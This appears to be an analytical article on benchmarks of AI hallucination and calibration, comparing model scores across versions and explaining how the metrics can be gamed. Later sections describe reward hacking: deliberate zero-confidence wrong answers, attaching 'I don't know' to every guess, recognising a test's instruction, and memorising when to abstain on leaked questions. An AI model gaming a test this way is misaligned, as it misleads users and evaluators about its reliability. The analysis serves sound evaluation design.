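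The November rows use version 1.1, and Artificial Analysis warns that its scores are not directly comparable with those on the first version. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as before, and is graded by GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas the launch results used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most models scored lower on the new questions because Artificial Analysis had removed those that had become too easy, although Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. A change of a few points between September and November may therefore reflect the test rather than the model. Carbon's error rate, however, is so far below those of earlier Google models that the new questions are unlikely to explain the difference.

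Even scores on the original questions moved slightly. Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88% when it first appeared, but 56% and 91% in the March results. Those results also list a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, compared with 48% at launch. The model is missing from the accompanying data, so the zero is probably a blank entry rather than a measured score.

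### More knowledge or more caution

A model can raise its net score by turning wrong answers into right ones, which is worth 2 points per question, or into abstentions, which is worth 1. If U is the share of questions that a model answers neither correctly nor wrongly, then wrong answers make up 1 − A − U, and:

- N = A − (1 − A − U) = 2A + U − 1
- Change in N = 2 × change in A + change in U

The first term measures the gain from right answers, and the second measures the gain from abstentions. U also includes partly correct answers. The next table applies this to pairs of models from the March 2026 results, in which Jackson and colleagues gave unrounded figures for more than 200 model entries. Both models in each pair come from the same set of results, which avoids the small shifts just described.

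| Older and newer model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Change in net score | From right answers | From abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 39% to 56% | 87% to 91% | +30 | +34 | −4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% to 55% | 91% to 50% | +17 | −1 | +18 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 41% to 38% | 82% to 51% | +14 | −6 | +20 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 38% to 44% | 51% to 80% | −7 | +12 | −19 |
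| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% to 40% | 47% to 46% | +12 | +15 | −3 |
| GLM-4.7, GLM-5 | 29% to 27% | 90% to 34% | +37 | −5 | +41 |

The two Google upgrades raised the score in different ways. Gemini 3 Pro gained 30 points because its accuracy rose, while its tendency to guess hardly changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then gained 17 points with almost no change in accuracy, because it declined to answer many of the questions its predecessor had got wrong. GLM-5 improved even more by abstaining. It answered 25% of the questions wrongly, compared with 64% for Z AI's previous model.

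The split is only approximate. A cautious model withholds some answers that would have been right, so its accuracy understates what it knows. A model also abstains less often as it learns more. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained a little less often than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but its hallucination rate was nearly the same, so it was about as cautious on the questions it didn't get right.

Anthropic's largest models did become less cautious. Claude 4.1 Opus gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about 33% of the questions in November 2025, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so for only 9% in September 2026. The hallucination rate rose from 48% to about 73%, but the net score still rose by 38 points because accuracy went from 36% to 67%. Anthropic had led the launch results through caution, but its later gain came from greater knowledge, and the net score alone doesn't show this change.

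GPT-6 Astra seems to have improved both by answering more questions correctly and by abstaining more. In September, Jackson and colleagues gave it a net score of 44, which is 24 points above GPT-5.5's in April. Its accuracy was at most 65%, so right answers account for at most about 16 points of the gain, and at least a third must have come from abstaining. Abstaining contributed even more to Google's next improvement. If the questions had stayed the same, it would account for about 14 of the 21 points by which Gemini 4 Carbon beat Gemini 3.1 Pro.

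Users can also choose how much a model reasons before answering, and this setting can change the hallucination rate as much as a new release does. GPT-5.2's rate was 61% at medium effort and 80% at its highest setting, while accuracy rose from 38% to 44%. The comparison above uses GPT-5.1 at high effort and GPT-5.2 at its highest setting, so some of the apparent loss of caution comes from the setting. More reasoning doesn't always raise the rate. GPT-5 mini's rate was 88% with minimal reasoning, 42% at medium effort and 54% at high effort.

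### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Unlike AA-Omniscience, which measures whether a model abstains, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) measures whether a model's stated confidence is accurate. Its prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and a program computes a calibration error from the confidences and whether the answers were correct.

The program uses the root-mean-square form of calibration error, which squares the gap in each confidence group, averages the squares with the same weights as before, and takes the square root. For the 100 answers in the first table, this gives √(0.40 × 0.15² + 0.20 × 0.20²) = 0.13, compared with 0.10 for the usual form. The root-mean-square form is never smaller than the usual one, because it gives more weight to large gaps.

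The benchmark's creators found high calibration errors in every model they tested. When Kalai and colleagues looked at its results in September 2025, eight months after publication, most models still had errors above 70%. Publishing the figure had not yet produced well-calibrated models, but eight months is a short test, and developers had built some of those models before the benchmark existed.

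Accuracy moved faster, with the best models gaining 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A gain of that size makes the calibration error harder to interpret. If a model always stated 100% confidence, a rise in accuracy from 10% to 40% would lower its calibration error from 90% to 60%, even though its stated confidence had not changed. The same effect made correctness-only training look good on HotpotQA. To show that stated confidence has improved, the calibration error has to fall by more than accuracy rises.

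A later measurement on the same questions suggests that high confidence persisted in at least one model. In the penalty experiment by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89% at high penalties. Calibration error is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model would need an accuracy above 39% for an error below 50%. The 89% figure can't be added to the benchmark's own series because the prompts mentioned penalties, and it doesn't show how much stated confidence improved in the strongest models of 2026.

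Missing confidences could also distort the trend. Under the official instructions, which Artificial Analysis reproduces, the judge records a confidence of 100% when a response doesn't give one, so a wrong answer with no stated confidence counts as completely certain. A later model that follows the format more reliably would get a lower calibration error even if it were no better at judging its own answers.

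Wrong answers in the benchmark's answer key are a larger problem, and they matter more as models improve. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a checked and revised version of the benchmark, measures how flawed questions bias accuracy and calibration. It cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. If a model answered 60% of these questions correctly and gave 60% as its confidence, but 30% of the reference answers were wrong, the judge would mark only 0.7 × 60% = 42% of its answers as correct. The model would then appear overconfident by 18 points. For a model with 10% accuracy and 10% confidence, the false gap would be only 3 points. Faulty questions could therefore hide a real improvement in the strongest models.

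Humanity's Last Exam measures accuracy and calibration error on the same questions but ranks models only by accuracy. Accuracy rose quickly, while calibration error was still very high after eight months. This may be because developers work on what determines rank. It could also be that calibration is harder to improve than accuracy, or that developers cared about neither figure and accuracy rose because models became more capable in general.

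### From short questions to conversations

A model that has learned to decline questions about a court case may still invent a case when drafting a legal memo. *HalluHard* (2026) tests for this kind of behaviour in 950 multi-turn conversations on legal, research, medical and coding topics. The model's replies are open-ended, and a claim counts as a hallucination if the reference given for it fails a check or doesn't support it.

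Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. On AA-Omniscience, it answered 32% of the questions wrongly, yet its net score of 13 was one of the better ones in the March results. A model near the top of a short-answer test can therefore still hallucinate often in longer work. The 60% and 32% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the model hallucinates twice as often in conversation. Web search helped a great deal, but the model still made unsupported claims when it could look things up, so missing facts can't be the only cause.

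Part of the difference is arithmetic. A short question gives a model one decision about whether to answer, while a long reply may contain many claims. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a reply contains at least one error is:

- 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% for ten claims
- 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% for twenty claims

A model that makes as few errors as Gemini 4 Carbon on short questions could therefore still make an error in many of its long answers. Real errors aren't independent, since a model that invents a case early in a conversation may build on it later. *HalluHard* reports that the hallucination rate depends on the turn's position in the conversation, the model's capacity, its reasoning effort and the type of question.

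A second reason to doubt that the gains carry over is that training a model to decline whole questions doesn't teach it to express uncertainty about one detail while completing the rest of a task. The AA-Omniscience prompt invites the model to say that it doesn't know, which it can do in one sentence. When a user asks for a memo or a program in a conversation, the model has to flag the uncertain detail and still write the rest.

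The most informative comparison would be between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had almost the same accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but the newer model answered 22% of the questions wrongly, compared with 40% for the older one. If the newer model also hallucinated much less in *HalluHard*, caution on short questions would seem to carry over to conversations. If both models did equally badly there, the gain would probably be specific to questions that invite a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5's results alone aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities, because they don't include a less cautious version of the same model.

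### Whether publication caused the change

Some models were already cautious before Artificial Analysis published any AA-Omniscience scores. The March 2026 results cover older models that it tested retroactively, including three generations of Anthropic's small Haiku model. The figures below are for versions without extended reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
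|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17% | 78% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13% | 42% | 36% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 14% | 25% | 21% |

Anthropic released all three before November 2025. Errors fell by about two-thirds while accuracy changed little, a larger change than from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the benchmark had appeared before Claude 3.5 Haiku, observers might well have credited it with this improvement.

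Hallucination rates can change a lot between models for reasons other than a benchmark's publication, as they did at OpenAI. The rate was 38% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, 87% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 and 51% for GPT-5.1. It rose to 80% for GPT-5.2 and about 86% for GPT-5.5, then fell to at most about 60% for GPT-6 Astra. The 31-point fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 happened before the benchmark was published, since Jackson and colleagues note in their launch post that GPT-5.1 had come out the previous week. (The Decoder's article omits this fall because it gives GPT-5's rate of 81% as GPT-5.1's.) Swings of 30 points between consecutive OpenAI models were normal both before and after publication, so a single large fall at another company is weak evidence of a response to the test.

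Developers also moved in different directions after publication. Google, Z AI and xAI released models that guessed much less, while Anthropic's largest models guessed more. MiniMax's hallucination rate fell from 88% for M2 to 67% for M2.1, then rose to 89% for M2.5. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model also had a rate of 89%. The change was uneven within Google too. In the March results, the rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82% for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If publication had an effect, it depended heavily on each developer's choices for each model.

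The best evidence for an effect is the timing and pattern of the changes at Google and Z AI. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 were in the results by early March 2026, about two months after AA-Omniscience joined the Intelligence Index. Both models' accuracy stayed nearly flat while their errors fell sharply. A developer would aim for this if it wanted a better score on the test without teaching the model more facts. Gemini's potential gain on the index was also the largest in the earlier calculation. But a company that wanted to please its business customers would aim for the same result.

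To estimate the effect properly, researchers would compare developers who could see the scores with similar developers who couldn't. No such comparison group exists, because Artificial Analysis published the results to everyone at once. Other developments at about the same time could each have led a developer to value abstention. Kalai and colleagues had released their preprint two months earlier, several groups had published rewards that improve calibration, and more companies were selling models for professional work. Anyone who compared only the months before and after publication would attribute all these effects to the benchmark.

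Jackson and colleagues kept the question set difficult by testing it on the models of the time, so it probably contains disproportionately many facts that those models happened to get wrong. A new model with the same amount of knowledge but different gaps would score somewhat better. This would raise accuracy more than abstention, so it can't explain the change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer training data can't explain much of the gain in accuracy, since fewer than 2% of the questions concern information that first became available in 2025.

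Developers could also have trained on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis released. Memorising all of them would add only about 4 points to the accuracy of a model that was right on 57% of the other questions (0.9 × 57% + 10% = 61%). When version 1.1 appeared, the average difference between 86 models' scores on its public and private questions was 0.2 points. This shows that the new public set is representative, but it doesn't test for memorised answers, because developers hadn't yet had a chance to train on that set.

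Humanity's Last Exam can't serve as the missing comparison group, even though its published calibration error had little influence on rank. It tests stated confidence, while AA-Omniscience tests abstention, and the two can change independently in the same model. If calibration improved on only one benchmark, the cause could be the difference in incentives or in what the tests measure. The same developers also saw both benchmarks.

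In a future version, an evaluator could create a comparison group by choosing half of its 42 topics at random, announcing that it will deduct points for errors in those topics, and scoring the other half on accuracy alone. If developers respond to the penalty, their next models should become more cautious on the penalized topics than on the others. A researcher could run a weaker version of this test now by translating the current questions, which are all in English, and checking whether the newer Gemini models are as cautious in other languages.

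Both designs would miss an effect that spreads. A model trained to abstain on tax law may also abstain more on medicine, just as the models that Shi and colleagues trained on unanswerable mathematics problems began to refuse factual questions. Both halves of the test would then improve, and the comparison would show no difference even though the penalty had worked.

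## What goes wrong when a calibration score becomes the target

Optimising a model for a calibration score usually improves the score, but it may not make the model's confidence any more useful. Calibration error, the hallucination rate and the net score can each rank a useless model above a useful one.

Most of the examples below use one imaginary model. Given 100 questions, it has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40, an 80% chance on each of another 30 and a 30% chance on each of the last 30. If it answers everything, it gets 38 + 24 + 9 = 71 right on average.

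### Perfect calibration error from a useless model

If this model states its true chance of being right on each question, its calibration error is zero. A model can also get zero by always stating its average accuracy, here 71%, or by getting every question wrong with 0% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States its true chances | 71% | 0 | 0.130 | 0.580 |
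| Always states 71% | 71% | 0 | 0.206 | 0.504 |
| Always wrong, states 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Brier score is worse for the constant 71%, but it is best for the model that is always wrong. Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy ranks the three models sensibly. This difference is the average of the correctness-plus-Brier reward described earlier, so the same formula can serve as both a reward and a test measure.

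Training on the Brier score alone can produce a model that is well calibrated but almost always wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics finished with an accuracy of 0.01% and a calibration error of 0.005. When the reward also included correctness, accuracy was 67% and calibration error was 0.024. Ranking the two models by calibration error would put the first ahead, with about a fifth of the second's error.

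A model that gives up on only some questions is harder to spot. The same study tested a reward of 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. Under this reward, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right scores higher on average if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states almost no confidence in it. The next table shows the results on HotpotQA questions, many of which lacked paragraphs needed for the answer.

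| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 42.0% | 0.551 | 0.549 | 0.53 | −0.128 |
| Correctness and Brier | 41.7% | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.75 | 0.213 |
| Correctness and logarithm | 9.5% | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 0.054 |

The model in the last row has the best calibration error, Brier score and AUROC, yet it answers fewer than a quarter as many questions correctly as the others. A high AUROC doesn't rule this out, because deliberate errors stated at 0% confidence are easy to separate from right answers. The problem is visible only in accuracy, or in a measure that includes it.

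A low calibration error can also hide overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out. After training with correctness plus the Brier score, the 3-billion-parameter model had an overall calibration error of 0.024 on mathematics. On the easiest third of the problems, it was right 95% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. On the hardest third, it was right 31% of the time with an average confidence of about 50%. Among answers given at the same confidence, underconfidence on easy problems offset overconfidence on hard ones. Someone who mostly asked hard questions would find the model badly overconfident. Evaluators can expose this by reporting calibration separately for each level of difficulty, as long as each group has enough questions.

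Accuracy minus the Brier score has its own weakness, because knowledge can make up for poor calibration. A model that gets 85% of the questions right and always states 100% confidence scores 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. Its confidence is uninformative, yet it beats the perfectly calibrated model in the first table, which scores 0.58.

### A hallucination rate of zero

If the imaginary model answers all 100 questions, its hallucination rate is 29/29 = 100%, because every response that isn't correct is an error. If it declines the 30 questions it is least sure of, it makes 8 errors and the rate is 8/38 = 21%. If it declines all 100, the rate is zero. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong also has a rate of 1/1 = 100%.

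In September 2026, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B (about 1 billion parameters), had the lowest hallucination rate in the results from Jackson and colleagues. Its rate was 1%, which means it answered at most one question in 100 wrongly. The next two models had rates of 12% and 13%. Small models tend to know fewer facts, so MiniCPM5-1B probably achieved this by declining nearly every question, though the rate alone can't confirm that.

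This weakness carries over to the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and non-hallucination a weight of 5%. A model that declined every AA-Omniscience question would earn 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5 index points from the test. That is slightly more than GPT-5 would earn with its launch results, since an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% give 3.9 + 0.95 = 4.85 points. The benefit is limited, because a model that also declined the index's other tasks would lose far more points than it gained.

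Reporting accuracy beside the hallucination rate reveals when a model refuses everything. The Brier score can also reveal this if the evaluator requires an answer and a confidence for every question and reports accuracy with the score. If the evaluator averages the Brier score only over the questions a model answers, the model can improve its score by avoiding difficult ones. The imaginary model's Brier score falls from 0.130 to 0.048 if it answers only the 40 questions on which it is 95% sure.

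### What the net score leaves out

On the net score, the imaginary model gets 71 − 29 = 42 points if it answers everything and 62 − 8 = 54 if it declines the 30 hardest questions, so the measure rewards declining, as intended. But a model with more knowledge that guesses at everything else scores 78 − 22 = 56. It ranks first despite making almost three times as many errors as the model that declines.

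The net score also fixes the threshold at 50%. Kalai and colleagues call this "not uniformly appropriate", though arguably better than the 0% threshold of accuracy tests. A developer who trained only for the net score would teach a model to answer even when it was only 51% sure. For the imaginary model, that policy gives 62 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If each error loses 9 points, it scores 62 − 72 = −10. Answering only the 40 surest questions scores 38 − 18 = 20, but the net score gives a developer no reason to teach that policy.

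A model that declined every question would have come fourth at the launch of AA-Omniscience, but no released model came close to doing this. Jackson and colleagues found that the two lowest attempt rates were 42% and 65%. They suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for an error instead of a whole point. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25, well ahead of one that always declined. However, the confidence threshold for answering would fall from 50% to 33%, so the test would reward some answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

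### Testing at several thresholds

An evaluator can state several thresholds in turn and score the model at each, rather than choosing one. The table shows how the imaginary model would score with five different policies. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns the threshold, so the maximum score is 100.

| Policy | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
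| Answer everything | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71.0 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 53.8 |
| Always answer when more than 50% sure | 62 | 77 | 84.5 | 89 | 78.1 |
| Answer everything if the threshold is below 71%, otherwise nothing | 71 | 71 | 75 | 90 | 76.8 |
| Answer when surer than the threshold | 71 | 77 | 84.5 | 92 | 81.1 |

The third and last policies get the same net score because they make the same choices at 50%. The policy that adjusts to the stakes ranks first over the four thresholds. Kalai and colleagues describe good performance across several penalties as evidence that a model can control its abstention.

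The thresholds can have different weights. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that averaging over all thresholds produces a proper scoring rule for any weights, as long as each is positive and their total is finite. A hospital could therefore give more weight to high thresholds than a quiz app would and still reward honest confidence.

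Three problems remain. First, at the 90% threshold, declining everything beats the fixed 50% rule by 90 to 89, so a test that used only a high threshold could favour a model that never answers. Second, the fourth policy uses only the model's average accuracy and doesn't judge individual questions, yet it gains more than half of the 10 points between answering everything and the best policy. To find out whether a model can identify its own errors, an evaluator therefore has to measure how many wrong answers remain when the model abstains on, say, a third of the questions. Third, users seldom state a rule, so the test also needs a version without one.

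### Learning the form of a test

A model can also score well by learning to recognise the test. Every AA-Omniscience question asks for a short, exact answer and comes with the same cautionary instruction, which Jackson and colleagues published in full. A developer could train a model to be cautious when it receives an instruction like this, without making it more cautious elsewhere. This could also happen by accident if every training example that rewards caution is a short factual question, since the model may not learn to be cautious in other tasks, such as drafting a contract.

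A model could also exploit a fixed abstention phrase. The AA-Omniscience grader ignores guesses that follow "I don't know", so a model could begin every doubtful reply with that phrase and still supply a guess. Its hallucination rate would fall to zero, but its users would read the same false answers with a warning attached. The warning would be useful if the model attached it to the answers most likely to be wrong, but not if it attached it to every answer.

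The same problem can arise from the definition of hallucination. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) counts a false statement as a hallucination only if it comes without qualifying language. Its examples of suitable qualifications include advice to consult a healthcare provider. A model that added this advice to every medical answer could avoid the label however often it was wrong.

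Vague answers offer a smaller loophole, because a partly correct answer earns 0 instead of −1. A model that isn't sure whether a figure is 24.8 or 25.1 can avoid a penalty by replying "25". That reply may be more useful than a refusal, but both earn 0 in the net score.

Leaked questions let a model memorise when to abstain as well as what to answer. Suppose a developer has 100 test questions that a model gets wrong, and trains it to reply "I don't know" to exactly those. If a wrong answer scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0, the model's total on them rises from −100 to 0, although it is no better at recognising which other questions it would get wrong. A check for memorised answers would not detect this, because the model hasn't memorised any answers.

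Direct evidence that developers train for calibration tests is hard to find, but there is evidence from other kinds of test. Wu and colleagues, who measured how reasoning training reduces abstention, cite research that used IFBench, a benchmark of 58 unfamiliar constraints, to show that models overfit to a small set of checkable instructions. It also found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards improved performance on unfamiliar constraints, so the overfitting comes more from narrow training than from training with a reward.

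Norman and his co-authors recall a more blatant case from 2015, when a research team claimed a 10.2% relative improvement on the previous best result in a public contest. It later emerged that the team had submitted 200 models for scoring, more than all the other entrants combined. A calibration leaderboard that allowed unlimited submissions would have the same weakness.

Even without any attempt to game a benchmark, training can also produce gains that are mostly limited to the kind of question it used. If a benchmark had contained only the kind of question on which Damani and colleagues trained their model, the model's score would have greatly overstated what the training had achieved.

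### What the public and private questions show

When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average.

A correlation this high means that a model's score on the public questions is a good guide to its score on the private ones, so developers can use the public set for practice. The correlation alone couldn't reveal a general leak, because it would stay the same if every model gained 20 points on the public questions. The average difference rules out such a leak at launch, since it shows that the public questions were not noticeably easier for models as a group.

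An average over 86 models is weak evidence about any one of them. If one model had gained 40 points from memorised answers, the average would have moved by less than half a point. The comparison was also too early to show any effect of training on the new public set. If Artificial Analysis chose the new public questions to match the full set, as it did for the original version, some of the agreement comes from that selection.

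Repeating the comparison for each new model would be more informative. With the original 600 public and 5,400 private questions, the difference between a model's public and private scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap of more than 8 points would be suspicious. A model with a private score of 20 would show such a gap if it had memorised more than about a tenth of the public answers.

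Even identical results on the public and private questions wouldn't show that a model is cautious in other kinds of work, because both sets have the same topics, format and instruction.

### How training and testing can check each other

An evaluator can find some of these faults before publishing a measure by training a small model to maximise it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tested more than a dozen reward formulas this way and showed which ones led the model to give up on questions. Each training run of its 3-billion-parameter model took between 20 hours and three days on part of one graphics processor, a small effort compared with the harm a flawed public benchmark can do. Such tests need to cover several kinds of task, since one faulty formula did no visible harm on one of the study's mathematics sets. A larger model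 might also learn to exploit a formula that a small one did not.

Tests can also show what a model hasn't learned from its training reward. A developer could train a model with a reward that combines correctness with a proper scoring rule, and an evaluator could then test it on tasks the developer hadn't used. The proper scoring rule encourages honest confidence at every level, so the developer doesn't have to guess which threshold the evaluator will choose. As described earlier, this training reduces accuracy somewhat and requires answers that a program can check. It also doesn't by itself train a model to abstain.

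Unfamiliar tasks protect the test from narrow training. If calibration is good on the trained tasks and poor on new ones, the developer knows the training needs more variety. The new tasks should differ in form as well as subject, for example by asking for a memo in which only one figure is uncertain. Such tasks are expensive to write and mark. Norman and colleagues drew on a political consultant with a doctorate in political science and a board-certified physician for 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnosis. They concluded that hallucination measures lack validity unless experts take part from the start. A question-writing program like the one behind AA-Omniscience makes new questions much cheaper but leaves more of the judgement to a model.

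For each threshold, the evaluator should report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A reader can then apply any penalty and see whether a better score came from knowledge or caution. The evaluator should also include a condition with no stated rule, and more than one wording, because Moon found that wording can change abstention more than the threshold does. Four thresholds and one condition without a rule, each in three wordings, require 15 runs instead of one. The evaluator could save money by asking the model for its confidence once and applying all the thresholds with a program, but that would measure the model's stated confidence, not its decisions to abstain. Separate figures also make it harder to name a winner, so journalists and buyers may give them less attention.

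How the evaluator runs a model matters too. Wu and colleagues reran published models under standard conditions and found that some reported gains shrank or disappeared. Two models' reported scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were 7.9 and 6.1 points higher than in the standardised runs, which they attribute partly to reports that averaged many samples. They propose that reports on models trained with checkable rewards should, as a minimum:

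- compare models that had the same number of attempts, and show how much the results vary;
- track calibration and abstention as well as accuracy;
- check how easily the result changes if a language model does the marking;
- screen the test for questions that the model may have seen in training.

They also suggest that developers consider stopping a training run early if calibration deteriorates, even while the reward is still rising. A developer can use a calibration test for this only if its questions are separate from the training questions. If the developer repeatedly uses the same test to choose where to stop, its results will gradually come to reflect those choices, so a final check needs fresh questions.

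Keeping most questions private makes that final check possible, but it also prevents outsiders from examining the questions or the answer key. Outside researchers could estimate how many of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong because they could see them. Norman and colleagues object to private tests more generally and want benchmark questions, code and scores to be open. They argue that without repeatable tests for internal use, teams will keep submitting models to the public scoring set, as the team did in 2015.

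The evaluator can address the second objection with a public practice set, and partly address the first by publishing questions after retiring them. Outsiders could then check old answer keys, though too late to correct rankings that buyers had already used. The evaluator would also need a steady supply of new questions. An independent auditor could inspect the private set while it is still in use, but this would add to the cost and require both sides to trust the auditor.

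### Measurement from outside the industry

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that neither builds models nor ranks them for buyers, published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* in 2026 as the first in a planned series of assessments. Over ten weeks, the charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day, and its staff marked repeated responses to 22 of the questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff assessed factuality, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility and transparency, which includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limitations.

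Many of the answers were accurate, but several chatbots gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated information as current. A test that sorts responses into right, wrong and abstained handles such answers badly. The best response to a question about voting rules may be a definite answer for England with a warning that Northern Ireland differs, which is neither a refusal nor a single fact.

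Asking a chatbot the same question every day also shows how often it answers correctly, which a single run can't. If it is right on 49 days out of 70 and wrong on the rest, its answers support about 70% confidence. If it sounds certain every day, its wording is overconfident even on the days when it is right. Full Fact scores consistency and the communication of uncertainty separately. Comparing the two for each question would give a rough test of calibration.

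The method can't replace a large benchmark. Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 responses per chatbot, but they cover only 22 questions. For a chatbot that is right on about 80% of such questions, the standard error is roughly 9 percentage points, too large to separate most competing models. Marking by hand also limits the project's growth. Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers so that anyone can challenge its judgements, but developers can also train on the questions and answers. Full Fact could reduce that risk by adding unpublished questions in later rounds and comparing the results with those on the original 22.
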